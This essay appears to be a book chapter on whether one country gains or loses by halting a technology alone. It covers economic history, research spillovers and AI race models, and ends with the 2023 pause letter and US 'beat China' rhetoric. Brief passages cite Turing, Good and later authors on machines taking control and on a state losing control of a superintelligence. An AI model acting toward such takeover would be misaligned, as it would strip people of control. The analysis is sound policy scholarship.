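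The economic historian Joel Mokyr has a fuller explanation of why societies stop. He begins with the historian Donald Cardwell's observation, in a 1972 book, that no nation has been very creative in technology for more than a historically short period. Mokyr calls this Cardwell's law. The law is loose, since "very creative" and "short" could mean many things, but the technological lead did pass from Italy to the Netherlands, then to Britain, and then to Germany and the United States.

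In Mokyr's view, societies lose their creativity because every successful technology produces people who will lose if something better replaces it. They may own the old machines or have spent years learning to use them. They can't usually win in the market, where customers prefer the cheaper or better product, so they turn to laws, guild rules, strikes or arson. *Technological Inertia in Economic History* (Mokyr 1992) argues that to succeed they need, above all, the support of the authorities. They have more reason to fight if their skills are valuable but useless for anything else, and they can organise more easily if they live close together and the losses fall on a few people while the gains are spread among many.

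In 1551 the English parliament banned the gig mill, a machine for finishing woollen cloth, and the ban held until late in the eighteenth century. By then the government generally sided with inventors, and parliament repealed the law in 1809. In the west of England, where workers had organised best against machinery, the woollen industry declined and other regions took the business. French craftsmen resisted more successfully than British ones. Armourers fought Honoré Blanc's attempts to make muskets from interchangeable parts, a method later known as the American System. Mokyr concedes that the effect of such resistance is hard to test.

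Resistance to new technology can also be useful. Mokyr points out that most inventions are failures, and that trying all of them would be enormously expensive for a society. But nobody can tell which ones are improvements without trying them. A government that stops a technology may therefore be protecting its people from an expensive mistake, or protecting a few guild masters at everyone else's expense, and it can be hard to tell which at the time.

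Mokyr argues that rivalry between states limits resistance to new technology. A king who lets his guilds block a better loom or cannon loses trade or territory to a king who does not, so he has a reason to overrule them. Europe could go on inventing even though each country eventually slowed down, because another was usually ready to take over. Mokyr's account offers a mechanism for the decline that Jeans thought obvious.

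But Cardwell's law also makes it harder to blame a country's decline on a decision to stop. If leaders lose their lead even when nobody decides to stop, a country that stops and then falls behind might have fallen behind anyway. Losing the lead also need not make a country poorer. Britain went from industrial leader to follower within two generations after 1850, yet its income per head rose by roughly half between 1870 and 1913.

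According to Mokyr, one reason Britain did not do worse is that it kept to free trade, which limited the power of anyone at home who wanted to shut out new technology. He also cites Cardwell's view that there might have been "virtually no innovation at all in Britain" without immigrants such as Marconi and Siemens. A country can get a great deal of its technology from foreigners, and since the 1990s economists have tried to measure how much.

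### How much growth comes from foreign research

David Coe and Elhanan Helpman published the best-known early estimate in 1995, in *International R&D Spillovers*. They studied twenty-one rich countries and Israel from 1971 to 1990. For each country they added up past spending on research, allowing for the fact that old research loses its value, to get a stock of research capital. They then calculated a foreign stock for each country by averaging its trading partners' stocks, giving more weight to partners from which it imported more. Their preferred equation was roughly

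log *F* = *a* + *b* log *D* + *c* *m* log *S*

where *F* is productivity (output per unit of labour and capital together), *D* is the country's own research stock, *S* is the foreign stock, and *m* is imports as a share of national income. They estimated *b* at about 0.23 for the seven largest economies and 0.08 for the others, and *c* at about 0.29. In a small country that imports half as much as it produces, a 1 percent rise in foreign research would therefore raise productivity by about 0.15 percent, nearly twice the effect of a 1 percent rise in its own research. In a large country whose imports are a tenth of its income, the foreign effect would be only 0.03 percent, far less than the effect of its own research.

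Coe and Helpman assumed that research spreads through imports. Wolfgang Keller tested this in 1998 by replacing each country's real trading partners with randomly chosen ones. Foreign research still appeared to raise productivity by about as much. This doesn't undermine the finding that countries benefit from foreign research, but it casts doubt on whether the benefit comes through trade. People may also learn from journals, from foreign investors or by taking a competitor's product apart. In 2009 Coe, Helpman and Alexander Hoffmaister repeated the original study with data up to 2004 and again found large spillovers, especially in countries with good universities and few obstacles to doing business.

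Jonathan Eaton and Samuel Kortum used patents instead of imports. An inventor has to pay for a patent in each country, so one who files in Germany presumably expects somebody there to use the idea. From patents, research employment and productivity, they estimated how quickly ideas spread. In a 1996 study of nineteen rich countries, they concluded that all except the United States got almost all of their productivity growth from abroad. In a 1999 paper on the five leading research economies, they found that research done abroad was about two-thirds as potent as research done at home, and that the United States and Japan together drove at least two-thirds of the growth in each of the five.

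Keller's 2004 survey of this literature put the foreign share at 90 percent or more for most countries. But the estimates depend heavily on method. In a 2002 study of industries in eight rich countries, Keller estimated that research done abroad accounted for only about a fifth of the productivity gains from research. In 2018 the International Monetary Fund estimated that knowledge from the five leading economies accounted for about 40 percent of the growth in output per worker in the industries of emerging economies between 2004 and 2014. Output per worker also rises when workers get more machines, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the higher ones.

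All these studies find that foreign research matters, and most suggest that it matters more to small countries than to large ones. The loss from a unilateral halt therefore depends a good deal on which country halts. Denmark does a tiny share of the world's research, so it would keep access to nearly all of it if it stopped. The United States would give up the largest single source of its growth, and its rivals would also lose something because they use American research.

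### What a country would lose

Suppose a country's income per head would normally grow by 2 percent a year, all of it from new technology. If it lost all of that growth, its income after twenty years would be 1/1.02²⁰, or about 67 percent, of what it would have been. If four-fifths of the growth came from abroad and the country kept that part, its income would grow by 1.6 percent a year and reach (1.016/1.02)²⁰, or about 92 percent, of that level. The table also shows results for other shares and for ten years, the length of the scientific holiday the Bishop of Ripon suggested.

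| Share of growth lost | Income after 10 years, as a share of its former path | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 98% | 96% |
| One-fifth | 96% | 92% |
| Three-fifths | 89% | 79% |
| All | 82% | 67% |

A country that loses one-fifth of its growth is 8 percent poorer after twenty years than it would have been, and 8 percent poorer than a rival that started level and kept growing at 2 percent. It is still 37 percent richer than when it stopped. A country that loses all its growth is no richer than when it stopped. This could happen if it banned foreign technology along with its own research, as the Erewhonians did, or if it lost the ability to use foreign technology.

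The arithmetic assumes that the loss begins at once. There would be years of existing discoveries left to apply, as McDougall argued in 1931, so the loss in the first decade would probably be smaller than the table shows. A more serious problem is the assumption that a country without researchers could use foreign research as well as before. Someone who has never worked on semiconductors will learn little from a paper about them. The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1989 that firms do research partly to understand what others have discovered, an ability they called absorptive capacity.

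In 2004 Rachel Griffith, Stephen Redding and John Van Reenen studied industries in twelve rich countries and found that, among those equally far behind the world leader, the ones doing more research caught up faster. In his survey, Keller likewise concluded that technology does not spread automatically and that countries have to invest at home to benefit from it. In another study he estimated that the benefit of foreign research fell by half with every 1,200 kilometres or so of distance, although distance mattered less by the 1990s than in the 1970s.

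Losing touch with foreign research can considerably harm a country even if its own laboratories stay open. During and after the First World War, scientists on the two sides largely lost access to each other's journals and conferences. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger showed in 2018 that the scientists who had relied most on the other side's research afterwards published less in leading journals and produced less work that others turned into patents.

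So 92 percent is optimistic for a country that closes every laboratory, and more reasonable for one that keeps enough scientists to read, test and adapt what others discover. Every country in the studies did some research, so none of the estimates shows what happens to a country that does none. The estimates also measure average productivity across the economy, so we can learn little from them about weapons, which governments keep secret. This gap matters because a single secret weapon might decide a war, which an 8 percent lower income would rarely do.

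### Limits on stem cell funding

From August 2001, the United States limited federal funding for embryonic stem cell research to work on cell lines that already existed. Private and state funding remained legal.

*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* found no significant effect on the total amount of American research, but Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern reached a less reassuring result in *Growing Stem Cells* (2012). They counted citations to the field's founding papers to compare how quickly American and foreign scientists built on them before and after the policy. American science might have been slowing for other reasons, so they made the same comparison for papers in RNA interference, another young and promising field that the policy did not affect. If Americans fell behind in stem cells but not in RNA interference, the policy was probably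 responsible.

They found that American stem cell research ran 35 to 40 percent below its expected level after 2001. Most of the shortfall came before the end of 2003, and the gap then narrowed. Researchers at the most prestigious universities, which could raise private money, and Americans who worked with foreign partners led the recovery. In 2004 California's voters approved three billion dollars for the field. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. A field can grow while producing less than it otherwise would have, and a shortfall of two or three years may not show up in a count over a longer period.

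The United States also benefited from foreign work. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Japan turned ordinary mouse cells into cells that behave much like embryonic stem cells. The next year his group and an American one did the same with human cells. American scientists then had a method that avoided the moral objection to using embryos. But they adopted it quickly because they had never stopped working on stem cells, and a complete ban might have left the country without the people to do it.

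### The supersonic airliner

In 1962 Britain and France agreed to build Concorde, an airliner that would fly at twice the speed of sound. President Kennedy announced an American competitor the following year. The US government chose Boeing's design, which was to be larger and faster than Concorde, and agreed to pay most of the prototypes' cost. By 1971 the government had spent roughly a billion dollars, and Boeing had not finished a prototype.

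Supporters of the programme argued, much as Jeans had, that Europe and the Soviet Union would continue and that the United States would lose aircraft sales, jobs and its leadership in aviation. Opponents objected to the cost, the noise around airports, the sonic boom and possible damage to the upper atmosphere. In March 1971 both houses of Congress voted to end the programme's funding. Boeing could have continued with its own money but did not, which suggests that it didn't expect to make a profit.

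The rivals continued to develop supersonic airliners. Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, after the British and French governments had spent more than a billion pounds on an aircraft they had first expected to cost less than two hundred million. Airlines had taken out more than seventy options to buy it, but nearly all withdrew. Only fourteen aircraft entered service, all with the state-owned airlines of Britain and France. British Airways later made an operating profit on its Concordes, but only because taxpayers had already paid for their development. The Soviet Tupolev Tu-144 flew before Concorde but carried passengers for only seven months.

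The United States avoided a large loss by stopping work on its supersonic airliner, and it kept its lead in airliners as Boeing sold the slower 747 all over the world. Airbus became Boeing's equal decades later by selling ordinary jets. Some people credit Concorde with teaching European manufacturers to work together, which may have helped Airbus, but the same firms could have learned to cooperate by building ordinary jets from the start.

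Congress was partly lucky, since it could not have known that the price of oil would soon quadruple and make fast aircraft that burned a lot of fuel even less attractive. But the rival aircraft was also one of the duds Mokyr describes, and Congress's critics were wrong to assume that whatever a rival builds must be worth having.

A country that stops making something may still influence how much its rivals gain if they were counting on it as a customer. In 1973 the United States banned civil aircraft from flying at supersonic speed over its territory, so Concorde could not use its speed on routes across the world's largest air travel market. Pan Am and TWA, the American airlines whose orders would have mattered most, dropped their options that year.

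## The argument applied to machine intelligence, from Turing to race models

Halting work on machine intelligence may do a country more harm than declining to build a supersonic airliner, a project on which its rivals lost money. If machines can do research, the country with the best ones may get ahead in every other field, and may also use them to build better machines. That would supply the premise Jeans's argument needs, that a country which halts cannot recover what it loses.

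### Turing and Good

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*, Alan Turing (1951) assumed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible and asked what would happen if people built them. He expected opposition from intellectuals who feared for their jobs. Because the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, he thought people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

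Turing accepted the Erewhonian professor's prediction but did not propose his remedy. He ended the talk there, without asking whether a country could decide not to build such machines or how its rivals would respond.

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on German ciphers during the war, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass the cleverest person in every intellectual activity (Good, 1966). Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, leading to what he called an "intelligence explosion". He began the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He finished the first draft in April 1963, six months after the Cuban missile crisis, when it was natural to think that humanity needed help. But he added that the machine would have to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep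 it under control".

In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers, and mentioned a proposal for "press-button peace" based on computerised cooperation between countries. By 1998 he had changed his mind. In a third-person note about himself, he said that "survival" in his old opening sentence should probably be "extinction". He now thought that "because of international competition, we cannot prevent the machines from taking over", and that people are lemmings.

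The best source for this note is *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from documentary filmmaker James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*. Good wrote the note as part of a biography for an award ceremony, but nobody read it aloud. The IEEE Computer Society, which gave him the award, does not include the passage in its *Irving John (Jack) Good*. But Barrat quotes it directly and explains that Good's former assistant, Leslie Pendleton, later gave him a copy, so there is little reason to doubt that Good wrote it.

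Good gave a conclusion with hardly any argument, and his comparison to lemmings does not fit it well. In the legend, lemmings follow one another over a cliff, and one that stopped would lose nothing, whereas Good's point about competition was that a country loses something by stopping.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had made an argument closer to Jeans's in 1993. In a passage quoted on a course page at Roanoke College, he wrote that every advance in automation brings a competitive advantage, "economic, military, even artistic". He thought the advantage so compelling that a ban only guarantees that someone else will go ahead. Like Jeans, he listed culture among the losses without explaining why. His claim also assumes that someone else can build the technology, which is more plausible for a small advance than for one that only the leading country is close to making.

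### Joy's case for relinquishment

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wanted people to stop anyway. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which builds things from individual atoms and molecules. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but he thought the new technologies would require only knowledge. He also thought their products might copy themselves, so a small group could do enormous harm.

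Joy considered building defences but rejected the idea. The engineer Eric Drexler, for example, had proposed an immune system made of tiny machines to protect living things from dangerous replicators. Joy replied that it might attack the living things instead. He saw relinquishment as the only realistic alternative, which meant limiting both the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge and the development of certain products.

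Joy took hope from President Nixon's unconditional renunciation of biological weapons. He thought the United States was safer if it never did the difficult work of creating weapons that others could then copy easily.

This is a good argument for a leader halting unilaterally, because it does not depend on rivals stopping. But it applies only to rivals that would have copied the leader, and the Soviet Union had capable biologists of its own.

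Joy wanted humanity to agree on what to relinquish, and did not ask any country to give up the new technologies alone. He thought an arms race was perhaps the greatest risk, since it would be very hard to end. He also saw that an agreement would be hard to verify. Nuclear tests release radioactivity that other countries can measure, and governments could keep military work in national laboratories. But companies would develop the new technologies for sale, so inspectors would have to tell forbidden work from legitimate work without giving away trade secrets. Joy thought this difficult but possible, with new protections for intellectual property and a strong code of conduct for scientists.

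### Kurzweil's reply

Joy had become alarmed after meeting the inventor Ray Kurzweil and reading part of his next book. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed that the dangers were real but opposed giving up whole fields. He asked whether we should tell people with cancer that we were cancelling all bioengineered treatments because somebody might misuse the technology. He said that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations".

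Kurzweil doubted that anyone could stop a field like nanotechnology, because it results from many separate efforts throughout industry to make things smaller. He argued that a broad ban would drive the work underground and leave only terrorists and other irresponsible people with the expertise. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he added that stopping these technologies would require a worldwide totalitarian system, and that even this would probably fail because the work would continue underground.

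Kurzweil's objections apply to two kinds of ban. His warning of economic suicide applies, if at all, to a country that stops while others continue. That country's scientists would not need to go underground, because they could work openly abroad. His worries about secret laboratories and a police state apply to a worldwide ban, under which no law-abiding country would fall behind another. "Suicide" is also too strong a word for the harm to most countries, since they seem to get much of their growth from foreign research.

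Whether a ban would drive work underground depends on what the work requires. Someone could hide a small biology laboratory much more easily than a factory making advanced computer chips. Kurzweil said underground development would continue "unimpeded by ethics or regulation", but secrecy would make it harder to hire staff, buy equipment and learn from other laboratories. A ban that only slowed secret work might give others time to prepare, but it might also do harm if it stopped the people who would have built the defences.

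Joy and Kurzweil disagreed less than this suggests. Kurzweil accepted "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a guideline against building machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. A country could follow this guideline alone and lose little, because it could continue nearly all its nanotechnology research. But such a narrow ban makes the verification problem Joy raised harder, since a laboratory doing forbidden work would look much like one doing permitted work.

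Kurzweil was also reassured by the example of computer viruses. He estimated that they had done damage equal to much less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit of computers, and he expected people to respond far more vigorously to anything deadly. They probably would, but their response would be of little use if the deadly thing had already spread.

Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, questioned whether the technologies would arrive as either man expected. They complained that tunnel vision in technological prophecy makes a future driven by technology seem unavoidable.

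### The technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009) and again in *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom proposed a precise version of the claim that technology is unavoidable. His technological completion conjecture holds that if research and development do not effectively cease, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, such as the ability to cure a disease or destroy a city.

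The conjecture is weaker than it may sound. It gives no dates, so a halt that delayed a weapon for three hundred years would not contradict it. It also concerns capabilities rather than particular inventions, and humanity as a whole rather than any one country. Bostrom acknowledged that it might be false. A technology might be possible in principle but too difficult for anyone ever to develop, or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research continued elsewhere.

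A lasting worldwide ban on one technology would be of the second kind. The conjecture therefore assumes that nobody will maintain such a ban, so citing it as evidence that nobody can would be circular. The conjecture is a stronger argument against a unilateral halt. If one country stops and the rest of the world continues, the capability will probably arrive anyway. The halt will have changed only when it arrives and who gets it first, though those changes may still matter a great deal.

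### How competition selects technologies

The conjecture does not explain why countries would go on developing technologies they might prefer to do without. *On Technological Determinism* (2015), by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, offers an explanation called military-economic adaptationism. Societies differ in the technologies they use and in how they organise themselves, and some of these choices make a society richer or better at war. Societies with these advantages conquer or outgrow the others, unless the others copy them in time. In the long run, the technologies that remain are the ones that help in competition, whether or not anyone would have wanted them for another reason.

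This resembles what Butler's professor said about the "race of competition", and Mokyr's account of rivalry between states. But Dafoe's theory is about many societies over a long period. Under the theory, any one society can refuse a technology, but a society that refuses a useful one will tend to lose ground.

Dafoe thought the pressure was weak where there is little military and economic competition, and where the available choices differ little in the power or wealth they bring. Tokugawa Japan, which stopped improving its guns while it faced no serious military competition, fits this well. He also thought the pressure was easier to see across continents and centuries, where the same useful inventions mostly spread, than in a single workshop over a few years, where people argue about designs and choose between them for all kinds of reasons.

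The theory is harder to apply to modern states, which rarely disappear when they choose badly. Very few have lost their independence through conquest since 1945. Competition now works mainly through imitation and fear, and a government can fear missing a technology that turns out to be worthless. Competition led governments to build Concorde, for example, only in the sense that they expected it to matter.

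Machine intelligence seems likely to meet Dafoe's conditions for strong pressure. People who want to stop it usually think it will be extremely powerful, and a government that shares that belief has a reason to want the technology. Whether the government also has a reason to be careful depends on what it expects to happen if it loses the race.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formalizes this reasoning in a model of teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. The winner causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

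A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. It gets 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is its enmity. A team with enmity 0 does not care who wins, while a team with enmity 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ, which is its lead measured in capability rather than time. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can win only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − *e* with probability *s*, an expected payoff of (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking the leader is therefore worthwhile when

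*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can be as careful as Δ/*e* without giving the other team a reason to overtake it. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the leader's safety is the smaller of 1 and Δ/*e*. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result without the algebra. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety depends on enmity as follows.

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Probability of disaster |
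|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, if the leader were completely safe, its rival could win with a safety level just under 0.8. Winning this way would give the rival almost 0.8, compared with only 0.6 if it let the leader win, so it would lower its safety to overtake. If the leader lowers its safety to 0.5, the rival would have to go below 0.3 to win. Its payoff would then be slightly under 0.3, while letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The rival no longer gains by overtaking, but the leader would lose the race if it were any safer.

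This is the safest of several Nash equilibria, sets of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. A rival that took even less care than 0.3 could force the leader to take less care, but the rival would regret winning that way.

Full caution by the leader alone is stable only when its lead is at least as large as the enmity. Either a bigger lead or less enmity can therefore help, and governments may find enmity easier to change. Armstrong and colleagues suggest joint projects, shared discoveries and agreement on common aims. They also mention that rivals might agree to depart from the equilibrium.

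### What the model implies about stopping

The teams in the model can slow down, but none of them can leave the race. If there were only two teams and the leader could withdraw for good, the other would have nobody to beat and would gain nothing by skimping on safety. It would choose complete safety, and the former leader would get 1 − *e*.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader's payoff is 0.5 if it continues and 0.6 if it withdraws, so it does better by stopping alone, even though its rival continues and wins. In general, withdrawing is better when the lead, Δ, is less than *e*(1 − *e*), which is never more than a quarter. A leader with enmity 1 would never withdraw, because it gets nothing from a rival's success. A leader with enmity 0.2 and the same lead doesn't need to withdraw, because it can win with complete safety.

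Two evenly matched teams are in the worst position. If both continue, neither can take any precautions without falling behind, and disaster is certain. If one drops out, it gets 1 − *e* and the other gets 1. Each would rather the other dropped out, much as in a game of chicken.

This is an exception to Jeans's argument, but it depends on three optimistic assumptions. The rival has to believe that the leader has really left, since it would otherwise keep cutting corners in case the leader came back. It must be willing and able to spend the time it gains on safety. And there must be no third team close behind. Suppose a third team is 0.05 behind the second and all three have enmity 0.4. If the leader withdraws, the second team's safety falls to 0.05/0.4, or about 0.13, because it now has to beat the third, and the leader's withdrawal would make a disaster much more likely.

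### Information and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens when teams know less about one another. They assumed that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means skill matters more than willingness to take risks. Teams may know everyone's capability (public information), only their own (private information), or no one's. The table shows probabilities of disaster calculated from their formulas.

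| Teams | Enmity | μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

The paper's formulas support only part of the general rule stated in its abstract, that more knowledge means more danger. Complete ignorance is never more dangerous than the other cases, but public information can be safer than private information when enmity and μ are both low, as in the third row.

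The difference comes from who takes risks. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety if it is weak, so a disaster can happen only if even the strongest team is fairly weak. When capabilities are public, the strongest team cuts corners whenever another team is close behind, however capable both are.

Adding teams makes a disaster more likely under no information or public information, at least until precautions become complete. With private information the effect can reverse, as in the last two rows. When skill matters a great deal, a larger group is more likely to include one team capable enough to be careful without losing the race. The model still usually supports merging teams rather than adding more.

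These results complicate the case for transparency. An agreement to stop requires each side to know whether the other has stopped, but in this model knowing how capable the other side is may increase the danger. An inspector who checks whether a laboratory is idle will probably also learn what it was able to do.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom wrote that openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good, but that publishing source code and scientific results, and perhaps revealing capabilities, might make the race so close that no team could win while using a safety method that slowed it down. The two-team formula shows why, since with enmity of 0.4, a leader that publishes enough to halve its lead from 0.2 to 0.1 also halves its safety, from 0.5 to 0.25. A leader that wants to be careful therefore has a reason to keep its discoveries secret,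 although Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

### Later models

In *The race for an artificial general intelligence* (2020), Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri modelled a race that teams could choose whether to enter. Research costs money whether or not a team wins, so teams with little chance stay out. They concluded that only the most competitive teams would take part and that there were unlikely ever to be very many. This makes the five-team results above less worrying. It also means a government may be able to reduce the number of teams by making competing more expensive or the prize less valuable. They recommended taxing AI and using public procurement to do this.

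In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han and colleagues studied how the length of a race affects its outcome. The developers in their model choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe work, and copy others who do well. If a developer can reach supremacy soon, those who ignore safety tend to win, and under some conditions society is worse off. In a long race, unsafe developers have more time to suffer setbacks. Under other conditions in the model, society gains from more risk-taking, so it does not support a rule that slows every kind of AI by the same amount.

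Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* applies this kind of reasoning to states racing for a risky technology. Models of such races differ in how sure the leader can be of winning. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the highest score always wins, so a rival far enough behind gives up. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Trager, better capabilities and fewer precautions make victory more likely but don't guarantee it.

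A long lead offers less protection when luck can affect who wins. Suppose the leader is completely safe. A rival that beats it with safety *s* gets *s*, and one that lets it win gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, so winning is better for the rival whenever its risk of disaster, 1 − *s*, is less than *e*. Even a distant rival may therefore cut corners if doing so gives it some chance of winning. It would accept a risk of up to 40 percent with enmity of 0.4, and almost any risk with enmity of 1. The leader then cannot make the race safe through its own caution, however far ahead it is.

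Two papers from 2025 modeled the race as a different kind of game. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman consider a race between states for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. They argue that a state has reason to race only if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, but that such an advantage would also make the race extremely dangerous. The losing state might start a war to avoid defeat, and the winner might lose control of its superintelligence. They conclude that the states face a trust dilemma (also called a stag hunt), not a prisoner's dilemma.

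Their argument is persuasive for governments that accept both the advantage and the danger. A government that believes in the advantage but thinks it can control the machine would still prefer to race whatever its rivals did, as in a prisoner's dilemma, so the race would go on.

Robin Young's *Who's Driving?* assumes that shared investments in safety become more valuable as more developers join, so cooperation can be each developer's best choice. This would help a country that wanted others to join a safety project, but it would not help much with a halt, since a rival that continues alone may gain more as others stop.

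### What the models assume

All these models treat each competitor as a single agent that weighs gains against losses, although governments contain officials who disagree and companies contain employees who can leave. Most also assume that carelessness brings an advantage. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* objected that teams might have to make an AI safe in some respects for it to work in the real world. Teams probably do have to fix ordinary faults, because customers notice them, but the objection is less reassuring about a fault that appears only after the machine has become powerful.

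Nobody has measured enmity or μ, so the percentages in the tables are illustrations, not forecasts. It is also unclear whether a race for AI has a finishing line. If the leader's advantage is temporary and others can copy it, losing is less harmful than in the models, and a country has less reason to cut corners or to fear a halt.

*Racing to the Precipice* also assumes that competitors know how much danger each precaution removes. A real government may think the danger is negligible, and it will then take fewer precautions than the model predicts, even with a long lead and a friendly rival. If the leader withdraws, a rival that sees no reason to slow down may then win the race.

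## The 2023 call to pause AI and the reply that China would not stop

In most race models, competitors can choose how much care to take, but they cannot all agree to pause. In March 2023, after the American company OpenAI released GPT-4, the most capable language model up to then, thousands of people signed an open letter asking developers of advanced AI to pause. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with threats to human survival, published the letter. One prominent reply was that a pause would only help China.

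### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange this quickly. More than 31,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers.

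The letter called for a halt to only one kind of AI development, so most research and use could continue. Companies could keep selling their existing models, and the signatories wanted them to make those models safer and more accurate. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outsiders would audit compliance.

The letter's signatories asked every leading developer to stop at once, so they were not proposing a unilateral halt. But the proposal was not quite a conditional halt either, because they did not say what a laboratory should do if the others refused. They did not mention China or specify which governments should step in. If only the American government had done so, American companies would have stopped alone. A critic could fairly have complained about any of this, or about the lack of a method for deciding whether an unfinished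 model was more powerful than GPT-4.

In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2024), a co-founder of the institute, later proposed a more precise limit. He would cap how much computation anyone may use to train a model and how fast the model may run. He estimated that training GPT-4 took about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Inspectors can count operations more easily than they can predict how powerful a model will be. Unlike the six-month pause, Aguirre's cap would last indefinitely, but it too would be international, and security features in the chips would verify compliance.

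### Schmidt's reply

Two weeks after the letter appeared, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told the *Australian Financial Review* that he opposed the pause "because it will simply benefit China". According to Prakash (2023), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*, he wanted the industry to meet as soon as possible and agree on guardrails instead. His reason is a short version of Jeans's argument:

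1. If American laboratories pause, Chinese laboratories will continue.
2. The Chinese laboratories will then gain ground.
3. This would be worse than whatever the pause might prevent.
4. American laboratories should therefore not pause.

The letter asked for a pause that included all key actors, so its signatories had not proposed the situation in the first premise. Schmidt presumably thought that Chinese laboratories would refuse to join, or would join and cheat. He may well have been right, since the letter gave no reason to expect otherwise. But this is an objection to the letter's chances of success, and it is at least as good an argument for delaying a pause until Chinese laboratories join as it is for having no pause. Jeans had made much the same objection to the Bishop of Ripon's proposal.

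The second premise is true in a weak sense, because a rival that keeps working while the leader stands still gets closer. It is much less clear that the United States would have lost its lead in six months. The Chinese company Baidu launched Ernie Bot, its answer to ChatGPT, in the same month as the letter. Prakash reports that the company lost three billion dollars in market value because investors were disappointed, and its chief executive admitted that the product was "not perfect yet".

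Schmidt said little in support of the third premise and a good deal against it. In the same interview he said that concerns about AI "could be understated", because large models develop abilities that nobody understands, and he warned of a race to the bottom in which companies release products without knowing what they are doing. Fox Business' *Former Google CEO says AI pause would 'simply benefit China'* quotes him as adding that China is "very smart". That is a reason to take the competition seriously, but it doesn't show that losing six months to China would be worse than the dangers he described.

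Other opponents of the pause raised objections that would apply even if Chinese laboratories had also agreed to stop. Sundar Pichai, who ran Google's parent company, preferred regulation to a pause, and Bill Gates doubted that a pause would solve the problems.

### The China argument in US policy

American companies used this argument before 2023. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restricting work on technologies such as facial recognition would make the United States fall behind Chinese competitors, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before release, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

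The argument became more common in 2025. In January, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on the same day that the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said the old order had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a Senate hearing in May at which the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China in the AI race, the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China", and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for sensible regulation "that does not slow us down". In July the administration published an AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" in its title.

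Lobbyists also used the argument to campaign for a moratorium on state laws regulating AI. Lawfare quotes advertisements saying that "we can't let China get the upper hand". In 2026 Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. In September Trump announced that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" when people in the industry were again calling for a slowdown.

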